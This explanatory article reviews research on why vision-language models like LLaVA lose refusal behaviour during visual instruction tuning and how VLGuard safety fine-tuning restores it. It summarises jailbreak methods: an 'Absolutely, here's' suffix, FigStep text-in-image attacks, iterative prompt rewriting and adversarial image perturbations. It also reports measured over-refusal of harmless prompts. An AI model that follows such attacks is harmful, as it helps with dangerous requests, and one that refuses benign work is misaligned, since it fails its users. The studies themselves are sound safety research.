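# Safety examples in vision-language training: mixed into instruction tuning or added afterwards

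## Why vision-language models stop refusing harmful requests

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about images. Developers usually start with a chat model that already follows instructions and has been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or bomb recipes. They then train it further on conversations about images, a step called visual instruction tuning. The resulting model can discuss images well, but it also complies with more harmful requests than the original chat model did, including requests that contain only text.

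Most of the careful measurements come from LLaVA, an open family of models first released in 2023, and its close relatives. These models are now old, and small at 7 or 13 billion parameters, but their data and training code are public, so a researcher can change one part of the training, retrain a model, and see the effect.

### Parts and training stages

LLaVA's image encoder turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted vectors and the user's text as one sequence and writes an answer. The first version, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used the image encoder of CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), a single matrix as the connector, and the chat model Vicuna. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with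 Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, raised the image resolution and added training data. The result was LLaVA-1.5, the model used in most of the experiments on restoring refusals.

Its training has two stages. The first trains only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs, while the weights of the encoder and the language model stay frozen (unchanged). The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains both the connector and the language model on 665,000 examples, with the encoder still frozen. Any loss of refusal on text-only requests must therefore happen in the second stage, because until then the language model has the same weights as the original chat model.

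The second stage is ordinary next-token training (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given an image $X_v$ and an instruction $X_{inst}$, training raises the probability of a reference answer $X_a$ that is $L$ tokens long:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{inst}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{inst,<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the connector and the language model, and the subscript $<i$ means everything before token $i$. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, and the loss has no term for preserving what the chat model learned earlier. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) lists the settings for the 7B model as one pass over the data, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 2e-5. The whole procedure takes about a day on eight A100 GPUs, with most of that time spent on the second stage.

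The second-stage data include conversations about photographs that GPT-4 wrote, short-answer questions from academic datasets, and text-only chatbot conversations from a collection called ShareGPT.

### Measuring refusal

Attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse or answers harmfully, depending on the scoring method, so lower is safer. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe, to judge whether each reply was harmful. The two methods can disagree. When LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote a fake product review on request, phrase matching counted a successful attack,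 but an earlier version of Llama Guard labeled the review safe. Attack success rates are therefore more comparable within one of these papers than between them.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill".

Four tests recur in this literature:

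- AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues in 2023, is a set of 500 harmful instructions in plain text.
- XSTest has an unsafe half of 200 prompts that a model should refuse and a safe half of 250 that merely look dangerous, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote the safe half to expose over-refusal.
- FigStep, from Gong and colleagues in 2023, delivers 500 harmful questions through images.
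- MM-SafetyBench also delivers harmful requests through images, in 5,040 text-image pairs that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, put together.

### The size of the loss

To isolate the effect of the training, Zong and colleagues gave the same text-only prompts to each vision-language model and to the chat model it was built on. They compared two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, and MiniGPT-v2, another open vision-language model, with Meta's Llama-2-Chat. They ran AdvBench twice, the second time appending an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". The table gives each chat model's figure first and the vision-language model's second, in percent. The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates and the last is over-refusal.

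| Chat model → vision-language model | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, unsafe half | XSTest, safe half refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.3 → 6.5 | 69.4 → 78.3 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 26.0 → 8.8 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.4 → 2.1 | 49.8 → 74.2 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 24.8 → 14.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0 → 19.0 | 7.5 → 22.5 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 31.6 → 11.2 |

Every attack succeeds more often after visual training, but the increase varies by model and type of request. LLaVA-1.5-7B still refuses more than nine in ten of the blunt AdvBench requests. It loses more refusals on the unsafe half of XSTest, while the 13B model loses the most when the suffix pushes it to comply. MiniGPT-v2 started from the most cautious chat model of the three and lost the most refusals on plain requests. Over-refusal also fell in all three pairs, so the models became more willing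 to answer harmful and harmless requests alike, rather than simply worse at telling them apart.

Some of these results depend on the judge. When Zong and colleagues scored the models with Llama Guard instead of phrase matching, MiniGPT-v2 still did clearly worse than Llama-2-Chat. But the difference between LLaVA and Vicuna nearly disappeared for the 7B models under the suffix attack (81.0% for Vicuna, 81.2% for LLaVA) and for the 13B models on unsafe XSTest prompts (1.0% for both).

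*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) found much the same pattern by hand-labelling 1,800 replies from three vision-language models and the chat models they were built from. The models were asked 40 questions on prohibited topics, both directly and behind jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their chat models. For LLaVA-1.5-13B the gap was 6 points on direct questions and 27.5 points behind a jailbreak. That fits the 13B row of the table, where the damage is barely visible on blunt requests but clear once the suffix is added. The annotators did not always agree (their agreement was 0.674 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their disagreement is unlikely to explain a gap of 27.5 points.

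Among these studies, Lee and colleagues found the largest loss of safety on text-only requests. They applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to Llama-2-Chat-7B after filtering the training data for harm. Llama Guard 3 screened every question and answer, an image classifier screened the pictures, and the researchers removed any example that either one flagged. Average attack success on text-only requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4% across two benchmarks. It rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which is built around jailbreak prompts. Attack success, measured every 400 training steps, climbed as training went on. With Vicuna-7B in place of Llama-2-Chat, it rose by a similar amount, from 11.6% to 58.7%.

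The two studies' results on over-refusal are hard to reconcile. Lee and colleagues report that Llama-2-Chat refused 68% of safe XSTest prompts before visual training and 19.6% after. The MiniGPT-v2 row above also shows a drop, but from a starting rate about half as high, for the same chat model and prompts. A difference in system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) could explain the gap in starting rates. Röttger and colleagues found that the 70B version of Llama-2-Chat fully or partly refused 59.6% of safe prompts with its original system prompt and 29.6% without one. For Vicuna-7B, the studies differ on the size of the drop. Over-refusal fell from 26.0% to 8.8% in the earlier study, but only from 27.3% to 25.3% in the later one. The rise in harmful compliance is better established than the fall in over-refusal.

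It is also unclear whether visual training damages only refusal or other language skills too. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-2-Chat averaged 51.4% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages both before and after visual training, which would mean that it lost only its ability to refuse. But in tests by Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 36.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 48.6% for Vicuna, the language model it was built from.

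Vision-language models refuse harmful requests far less often in images than in text. FigStep succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B 90.4% of the time and against MiniGPT-v2 93.6%. These rates have no baseline from before vision-language training, since a chat model without an image encoder cannot take the test. They therefore don't separate any refusal the training removed from refusal the model never had for images.

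Newer open models refuse most harmful requests made in text alone. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, and found refusal rates of 79.2% to 99.6% for direct requests of this kind. The study did not test the chat models they were built on, so its results don't show how much visual training reduced refusal or how much developers later restored. The models remain weaker against harmful pictures. When only the picture was harmful and the text was a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4%.

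Vision-language models also refuse harmful requests less often when asked to mark the image instead of answering in writing. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests, one version asking for a written answer and the other for a point or a box drawn on the image. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the point or box, depending on the kind of harm, and a system prompt about safety did not close the gap.

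### Cleaning the data, and the difference LoRA makes

One obvious possible cause is harmful material in the training set. Zong and colleagues ran LLaVA's training data through Llama Guard, which flagged 247 samples, or roughly 0.04% of the second-stage examples. These included sexually explicit text, insults aimed at religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. The true number is probably higher, since Llama Guard misses some harmful samples. The team removed the flagged samples and retrained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

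They did this with full fine-tuning, which updates all the language model's weights, and with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attack success rates, again in percent and for text-only requests, were as follows.

| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, unsafe half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, before visual training | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 |
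| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 10.6 | 82.3 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA, cleaned data | 6.0 | 76.0 | 21.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, before visual training | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, full | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, full, cleaned data | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 4.4 | 82.7 | 14.5 |
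| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA, cleaned data | 1.0 | 63.3 | 10.5 |

Cleaning the training data helped in every comparison but never fully restored Vicuna's level of safety. On the unsafe half of XSTest, the fully fine-tuned 7B model recovered 4 of the 17 points it had lost. The 13B model recovered 3.5 of 4.5 points, but that is only seven of the test's 200 prompts. It is striking that so few training examples did measurable harm, but most of the 7B model's loss on that test has some other cause.

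Under Llama Guard, the gain from cleaning is less consistent. After cleaning, the attack success rate on plain AdvBench rose from 6.9% to 9.4% for the fully fine-tuned 7B model, while the LoRA version's rate under the suffix attack fell to 65.3%, below Vicuna's 81.0%. FigStep attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against every cleaned model. The filtered-data experiment by Lee and colleagues also found a loss of safety after thorough filtering, but it didn't measure how large the loss would have been without filtering. Neither team could guarantee that its classifier caught everything. Even so, relying on data filtering alone is likely to produce a model noticeably less safe than the chat model it started from. Researchers disagree about why harmless data has this effect.

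LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning on all three tests at both model sizes, by 4 to 8.5 points in most comparisons. It changes far fewer parameters, so it might be expected to disturb the model less. Zong and colleagues conjectured that LoRA learns more effectively from small amounts of data and so picks up more from the few harmful samples. The cleaned runs support this conjecture, because removing those samples brought the two methods within 3 points of each other everywhere except the unsafe half of XSTest at 13B, where LoRA was still 4 points worse. Developers who use LoRA to save money therefore have more reason than most to screen their data first, although screening alone will not be enough.

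Developers can train refusals back into the model in two ways. Both use safety examples, which are conversations where a harmful request, usually with an image, gets a refusal or a safe reply. In mixed fine-tuning, developers add these examples to the visual instruction tuning data and train once on everything. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they finish visual instruction tuning first, then train briefly on safety examples, usually with some harmless examples included so that the model keeps answering normal requests.

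## How the two procedures are carried out

Zong and colleagues tried both procedures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and MiniGPT-v2, using VLGuard, a safety dataset they built for the purpose. VLGuard is public and small, and most later comparisons of the two procedures also use it, so its quirks affect much of the evidence.

### The VLGuard dataset

VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images, of which 977 count as harmful and 1,023 as safe. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a refusal. Each safe image comes with two instructions, a harmless one with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. That makes about 3,000 instruction-response pairs, 2,000 of them with refusals.

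The paper's appendix reverses the image counts, giving 1,023 harmful and 977 safe, and its breakdown by type of harm also adds up to 1,023. The discrepancy matters little because it changes only the number of answered instructions. Every image has exactly one refused instruction, so there are 2,000 refusals on either count.

The images come from five older collections. Privacy Alert, a set of Flickr photographs labeled as private or fit to publish, supplied 900, and a collection of hateful memes supplied 500. The rest are pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes (300), clickbait and deceptive advertisements (200), and political memes (100).

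GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, sorted the images and wrote all the text. It received the same prompt for every image, with three steps:

1. Decide whether the image is harmful.
2. If it is, pick a category of harm and write an instruction about the image. Then refuse the instruction and explain why, in 100 to 200 words.
3. If it is safe, write one question about what the image shows and another that OpenAI's usage policy forbids answering. Answer the first, and explain the refusal of the second.

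One of the safe images shows a woman watching a musician play. The harmless instruction asks what her expression suggests about her interaction with him, and the answer is that she looks interested or curious and seems to be listening closely. The harmful instruction asks, in wording that doesn't look alarming, for personal details about the people in the picture. The response is a refusal that cites the usage policy and the risk that sharing such details could pose to people.

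Pairs like this one are meant to make a model take the request into account. The same picture appears with an answer and with a refusal, so the model can't learn to refuse from the picture alone. It can still learn to do that with the harmful images, because every instruction about them in VLGuard is paired with a refusal, even a request to say what the image is about. A developer who wants a model that can describe a hateful meme to a content moderator would have to change this part of the data.

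Training on VLGuard also teaches the model one company's policy from late 2023. Its categories include tailored medical, legal and financial advice alongside violence and hate. In one example, the image shows a recommended treatment for ringing in the ears, the instruction is to follow that advice, and the response refuses and recommends a qualified healthcare provider. Such refusals may suit a general assistant but would be a poor fit for a health information service.

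GPT-4V's harm labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 100 samples without knowing how GPT-4 had labeled them, and agreed with it on 81. The researcher judged 11 of the 50 samples labeled safe to be unsafe, and 8 of the 50 labeled unsafe to be safe. If the training set has a similar error rate, a few hundred of its images are mislabeled by this researcher's standard.

A separate test set of 1,000 images has the same structure, with 558 safe images and 442 harmful ones. It is used for three tests: harmless instructions about safe images, harmful instructions about safe images, and instructions about harmful images. The first measures helpfulness and the other two measure safety. The test images come from the same five collections as the training images, and GPT-4V wrote their instructions from the same prompt. A good score therefore shows that the model learned the behavior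 in VLGuard's training data, but is weaker evidence that it handles other kinds of harmful requests safely.

### The mixed run and the post-hoc run

For mixed fine-tuning, Zong and colleagues added VLGuard to the visual instruction tuning data and reran that stage with its original settings. The first stage, which trains the connector, stays unchanged. A new dataset needs no special handling in LLaVA-1.5, because Liu and colleagues pooled all their datasets and sampled every example with the same probability. Zong and colleagues also published a script that converts VLGuard to LLaVA's data format, so developers can use the model's own training code.

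Post-hoc fine-tuning starts from the finished vision-language model and trains it on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples drawn at random from the model's own training data. The ordinary examples keep the model from refusing too much. Full fine-tuning of the 7B model took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs, and LoRA was faster.

The table compares the two runs for full fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only the 2,000 refusals count as safety examples in the safety share, and the last two rows are calculated from the others.

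| | Mixed | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Vicuna-7B and the first-stage connector | finished LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Ordinary data | 665,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
| From VLGuard | about 3,000 pairs | about 3,000 pairs |
| Safety share | 0.3% | about 25% |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 2e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Weight updates | about 5,200 | about 190 |
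| Refusals per batch, on average | 0.4 | 32 |

The 13B model used the same post-hoc settings. With LoRA, the post-hoc learning rate was 2e-4 for both sizes, again for three passes.

In the mixed run, most batches contain no refusals, and the model sees each refusal only once. In the post-hoc run, refusals make up a quarter of every batch, and the model sees each one three times within 190 updates.

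Including VLGuard in a planned training run adds only about 24 updates. Repeating a finished run to include it takes much more compute. Liu and colleagues put LLaVA-1.5's second stage at about 20 hours on eight A100s, or 160 GPU-hours. That figure seems to be for the 13B model, so the 7B model would need less, but adding VLGuard afterwards to the 7B model took under two GPU-hours.

MiniGPT-v2 needed slightly different handling. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained it in three stages (*MiniGPT-v2*, 2023), and the safety data are added in the third, which teaches the model to hold a conversation. That stage uses LoRA and took about seven hours on four A100s, so repeating it takes much less compute than repeating the first, which took 90 hours on eight. It also gives some datasets more weight than others, so anyone who adds safety examples has to decide how often the model should see them. In Zong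 and colleagues' mixed run, safety examples made up 0.1% of the data. Their post-hoc run was a single pass at a learning rate of 1e-5.

Chen and colleagues had already added a text-only instruction dataset to the third stage of this model's training, because long training on images can weaken a language model's conversational ability. VLGuard similarly mixes in data to repair the model's refusals.

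### One training objective for both

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write safety fine-tuning as the minimization of a weighted sum of two losses. In slightly different notation, it is

$$\min_\theta \; L_s(\theta) + \gamma L_o(\theta)$$

$L_s$ is the average loss on safety examples, $L_o$ is the average loss on ordinary ones, and $\gamma \ge 0$ is the weight on the ordinary loss. Each example's loss is the usual next-token loss, and a refusal is treated like any other reference answer, so no special training method is needed.

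Neither of Zong and colleagues' procedures sets $\gamma$ by hand. Its value follows from the composition of the data. Suppose a run pools $N_s$ safety examples with $N_o$ ordinary ones and samples them all equally. The average loss over the pool is then

$$\frac{N_s L_s + N_o L_o}{N_s + N_o} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_o}\left(L_s + \frac{N_o}{N_s} L_o\right)$$

The factor in front of the bracket is a constant, so it doesn't affect which weights minimize the loss. Dropping it leaves the objective above with $\gamma = N_o / N_s$, the number of ordinary examples for each safety example.

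VLGuard's answered instructions are harmless, so they count as ordinary data. The mixed run on LLaVA-1.5 has about 666,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 refusals, so $\gamma$ is about 333. The post-hoc run has about 6,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 refusals, so $\gamma$ is about 3. Training on VLGuard alone would give a $\gamma$ of about 0.5. A developer can move between these cases by adding or removing ordinary data, or by repeating some examples more often than others.

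These values are approximate because they weight every example equally. If the training code averages the loss over tokens instead, long answers count for more. VLGuard's refusals average about 50 words for safe images and between 64 and 94 for harmful ones, depending on the type of harm. In LLaVA's data, about 310,000 of the 665,000 examples come from datasets where the expected answer is a single word, a short phrase or the letter of a multiple-choice option. With token averaging, refusals therefore probably carry more weight in the mixed run than the safety share of 0.3% suggests.

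The objective also doesn't specify the starting model or the length of training. Both matter in runs this short, so two runs with the same $\gamma$ could produce different models. Mixed fine-tuning starts from a chat model that still refuses most harmful text requests, so the safety examples mainly have to preserve that behavior and extend it to images. Post-hoc fine-tuning starts from a model that has already lost part of that behavior and has already trained on the 5,000 ordinary examples. Repeating those examples therefore adds little new information and mostly helps preserve the model's other behavior while it trains on the refusals.

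### Safety results

Before safety tuning, the three models were about as unsafe as their contemporaries. Zong and colleagues ran the VLGuard test set on ten open vision-language models from 2023, which answered between 62% and 99% of the harmful instructions about safe images and between 42% and 99% of the instructions about harmful images.

The next table shows the effect of each procedure, in percent, as measured by phrase matching. The LLaVA rows are for full fine-tuning and the MiniGPT-v2 rows are for LoRA. The last column shows over-refusal and the others show attack success rates, so lower is better in every column.

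| Model | FigStep | VLGuard, safe image, harmful instruction | VLGuard, harmful image | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, safe half refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 90.4 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 6.5 | 78.3 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 92.9 | 80.7 | 55.9 | 2.1 | 74.2 | 14.8 |
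| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 16.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 22.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 0.0 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 16.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 2.0 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Both procedures bring most attack success rates close to zero. The drop on FigStep is more informative than the drop on VLGuard's own test set, because the FigStep questions come from a different team and are presented as images of text. FigStep may be closer to the training data than it looks, though, since VLGuard contains many memes and advertisements that also have text in them.

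On text, the tuned LLaVA models are in some respects better than the chat models they came from. The suffix attack succeeded 69.4% of the time against Vicuna-7B, compared with 10.6% and 13.1% against the two tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Vicuna-7B also refused 26.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, more than either tuned version. Safety tuning therefore did more than restore Vicuna's original behavior. MiniGPT-v2 recovered less completely. Its two tuned versions answered 4% and 6% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 3% for Llama-2-Chat, and they still answered more than 10% of the instructions about harmful images. Too few passes over the data can't fully explain this, because LLaVA also received only one pass in the mixed run.

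The differences between mixed and post-hoc fine-tuning are small and don't all favor the same procedure. Mixed fine-tuning did better against the suffix attack at 7B and worse at 13B. Models trained with it refused fewer safe XSTest prompts in all three pairs, but the margin was only 4 of the 250 prompts at 7B and 17 at 13B. With LoRA the pattern reversed, with a gap of 16 prompts at 7B and 1 at 13B. Margins that vary this much with the training method are a weak basis for choosing between the procedures. Scores on general capability tests mostly held steady or rose slightly under both procedures.

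Llama Guard's classifications mostly support these results. The FigStep attack success rate is also zero by this measure for every tuned LLaVA model. The clearest exception is the mixed LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on plain AdvBench, where the attack success rate was 0.2% by phrase matching and 10% by Llama Guard. Some of that model's replies may have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content, or Llama Guard may have misclassified them.

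Stronger attacks still sometimes succeed after either procedure. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to try to make the target model comply. This worked 62% of the time against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% after post-hoc fine-tuning and 20% after mixed fine-tuning. Zong and colleagues limited the search depth to save computing time, so a deeper search would probably succeed more often.

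An attacker who has the model's weights can undo most of the benefit. In another test, the researchers used the weights to compute small changes to an image that make the model more likely to produce toxic text. With the unaltered image, 39.0% of the original model's outputs were toxic, compared with 19.3% after mixed fine-tuning and 15.2% after post-hoc fine-tuning. With the altered image, these shares rose to 49.1%, 41.5% and 37.9%. Post-hoc fine-tuning did slightly better in this test and mixed fine-tuning did clearly better in the rewriting test, so neither procedure was consistently more robust.

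### Human comparison

Automatic judges can miss a change in the quality of replies, so Zong and colleagues also asked three people to compare each tuned model with its original. They drew 30 examples at random from each of the three VLGuard tests. For each example, the raters saw both models' replies without knowing which model wrote which, and had to pick the better one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the tuned model won.

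| Tuned model | Safe image, harmless instruction | Safe image, harmful instruction | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed | 50.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc | 55.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed | 42.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc | 51.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 46.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 52.0 | 76.7 | 86.7 |

The raters strongly preferred the tuned models' replies to harmful requests. They had no clear preference on harmless requests, which suggests that the tuned models stayed about as helpful. But 30 examples are too few to detect a modest loss. If the tuned and original models were equal, chance alone would often move a result by 9 points in either direction, so even the mixed 13B model's 42% is compatible with no change.

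The post-hoc models score 5 to 10 points higher on harmless requests in all three pairs, so their replies may be slightly better. However, the gaps are about as large as the noise, and no rater compared a mixed model directly with a post-hoc one.

### Who can use which procedure

Zong and colleagues conclude that both procedures work, and their results give little reason to prefer either on safety grounds. Some later comparisons conflict with these findings. Regardless of which is safer, many developers have to choose based on the data and computing power available to them.

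Mixed fine-tuning requires the original training data and enough computing power for a full run of visual instruction tuning. It suits a team that has its own training data and either has not started training or already plans to retrain. Zong and colleagues recommend that such teams include VLGuard from the beginning.

Post-hoc fine-tuning requires only the model's weights, the safety examples and a few thousand ordinary examples, which can come from another source if the original data are unavailable. It is the only one of the two procedures open to someone who has downloaded a model whose training data are private. It is also easier to repeat, for instance when a developer wants to change what the model refuses. Readers can inspect the results of both procedures without training a model by downloading LoRA versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where *VLGuard*'s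 first author posted the mixed and post-hoc versions under the username ys-zong.

Post-hoc training is now close to the standard meaning of "safety fine-tuning". A survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), describes safety fine-tuning as adapting a pre-trained model without full retraining, which excludes the mixed procedure. Recent experiments with VLGuard also tend to start from finished models. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VLGuard and general visual instruction examples as part of a larger method, keeping the image encoder frozen as in LLaVA.

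VLGuard's benefits don't always carry over to newer models. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with and without VLGuard training on 195 everyday conversations in which a danger emerges gradually, such as a cutting board that held raw chicken a few messages earlier. The model had to notice the danger and deal with it, and an uninformative refusal counted as a failure. It handled 2.9% of the conversations safely without the training and 1.9% with it, while the share in which it was helpful fell from 3.9% to 0.3%. VLGuard contains single requests that a model should either answer or refuse, so it is not surprising that training on it doesn't teach this skill. The fall in helpfulness is more worrying for anyone who plans to use VLGuard on a newer model.

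## What the safety examples teach the model

Training on VLGuard's 2,000 refusals cut FigStep's success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 90.4% to zero. That is very little data for learning what makes a request harmful. Researchers disagree about what the model learns instead, and the answer affects which safety examples are worth collecting.

Zong and colleagues attribute the original loss of safety to forgetting. They argue that visual instruction tuning overwrites part of the chat model's safety training, so safety examples have to teach it again. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* that the model still recognizes harmful requests but has acquired a compliance bias, a tendency to answer everything. Nearly every reply in visual instruction tuning data does what the user asked, so the model learns to answer any prompt that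 comes with an image. If so, safety examples only need to bring refusal back as an option.

If the model has forgotten how to recognize harm, safety examples should work only if they have realistic harmful requests, relevant images and good explanations. If the model is only biased towards complying, almost any refusals should work, even refusals of harmless questions. Wang and colleagues tested both predictions.

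### Changing the content of VLGuard

They first altered VLGuard one feature at a time, producing five new versions:

- **Single-turn:** they split each two-question conversation about a safe image into separate examples, so the model no longer saw an answer and a refusal side by side.
- **Harmful requests only:** they removed the harmless instructions and their answers.
- **Unrelated images:** they swapped in random harmless pictures from LLaVA's training data.
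- **Fixed refusal:** they replaced every refusal with the same short sentence.
- **Generic reasons:** they replaced VLGuard's explanations with vague ones about the model's programming, which had nothing to do with the request.

They mixed each version with 5,000 ordinary examples and used LoRA to fine-tune four finished models. These were LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B versions of LLaVA-NeXT, the next model in the family.

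Standard VLGuard brought attack success, measured by phrase matching, below 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench and to zero on FigStep for all four models. The altered versions did almost as well. Both rates stayed below 3% in 19 of the 20 runs. The exception, which Wang and colleagues do not explain, was the Llama-3 model trained with unrelated images, on which FigStep attacks still succeeded 38.4% of the time.

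These rates are so close to zero that any differences between the models are hard to see. The unsafe prompts in XSTest, which are text only, are a more sensitive test. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model failed to refuse.

| Safety data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.5 | 15.5 | 41.5 | 16.5 |
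| Standard VLGuard | 3.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Single-turn | 4.5 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 |
| Harmful requests only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Unrelated images | 7.0 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| Fixed refusal | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| Generic reasons | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Training with unrelated images worked less well than standard VLGuard in all four models, though most of the gaps were only 5 to 11 prompts out of 200. The Llama-3 model did not improve at all with unrelated images. The results may be worse because some VLGuard instructions are harmful only when paired with their original image. With a random image, they become harmless questions answered with refusals, so the training data contains fewer examples of real harm.

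The quality of the refusals mattered less. Training on a single fixed refusal sentence worked at least as well as training on GPT-4V's careful explanations. But the fixed sentence raised over-refusal on XSTest by about 6 points in two of the four models, so the explanations may help prevent models from refusing harmless prompts.

These results fit the compliance-bias account better than the forgetting account, since a model relearning what is harmful should benefit from explanations and contrasting examples. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all five versions kept the wording of VLGuard's harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues found that models tuned on VLGuard partly rely on superficial wording to decide whether to refuse, and none of these changes would have removed such cues.

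### Refusing harmless medical questions

Wang and colleagues then removed all harmful requests from the training data. They took 2,000 questions from LLaVA-Med, a set of conversations about biomedical images, and replaced each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They left off the final period and the marker that ends a reply, so the model learned how to begin a refusal but not how to continue it. As before, they added 5,000 ordinary examples and trained with LoRA.

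The next table compares this data with standard VLGuard. The last column shows over-refusal rates and the others show attack success rates, all in percent. Lower is better in every column. Yi-VL-6B is another open vision-language model.

| Model and safety data | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | XSTest, unsafe half | XSTest, safe half refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 96.4 | 100.0 | 24.5 | 8.0 |
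| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 22.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, medical refusals | 5.6 | 0.2 | 18.0 | 9.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 97.8 | 99.8 | 15.5 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLGuard | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, medical refusals | 1.8 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral), original | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral), VLGuard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
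| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral), medical refusals | 2.6 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 8.8 |
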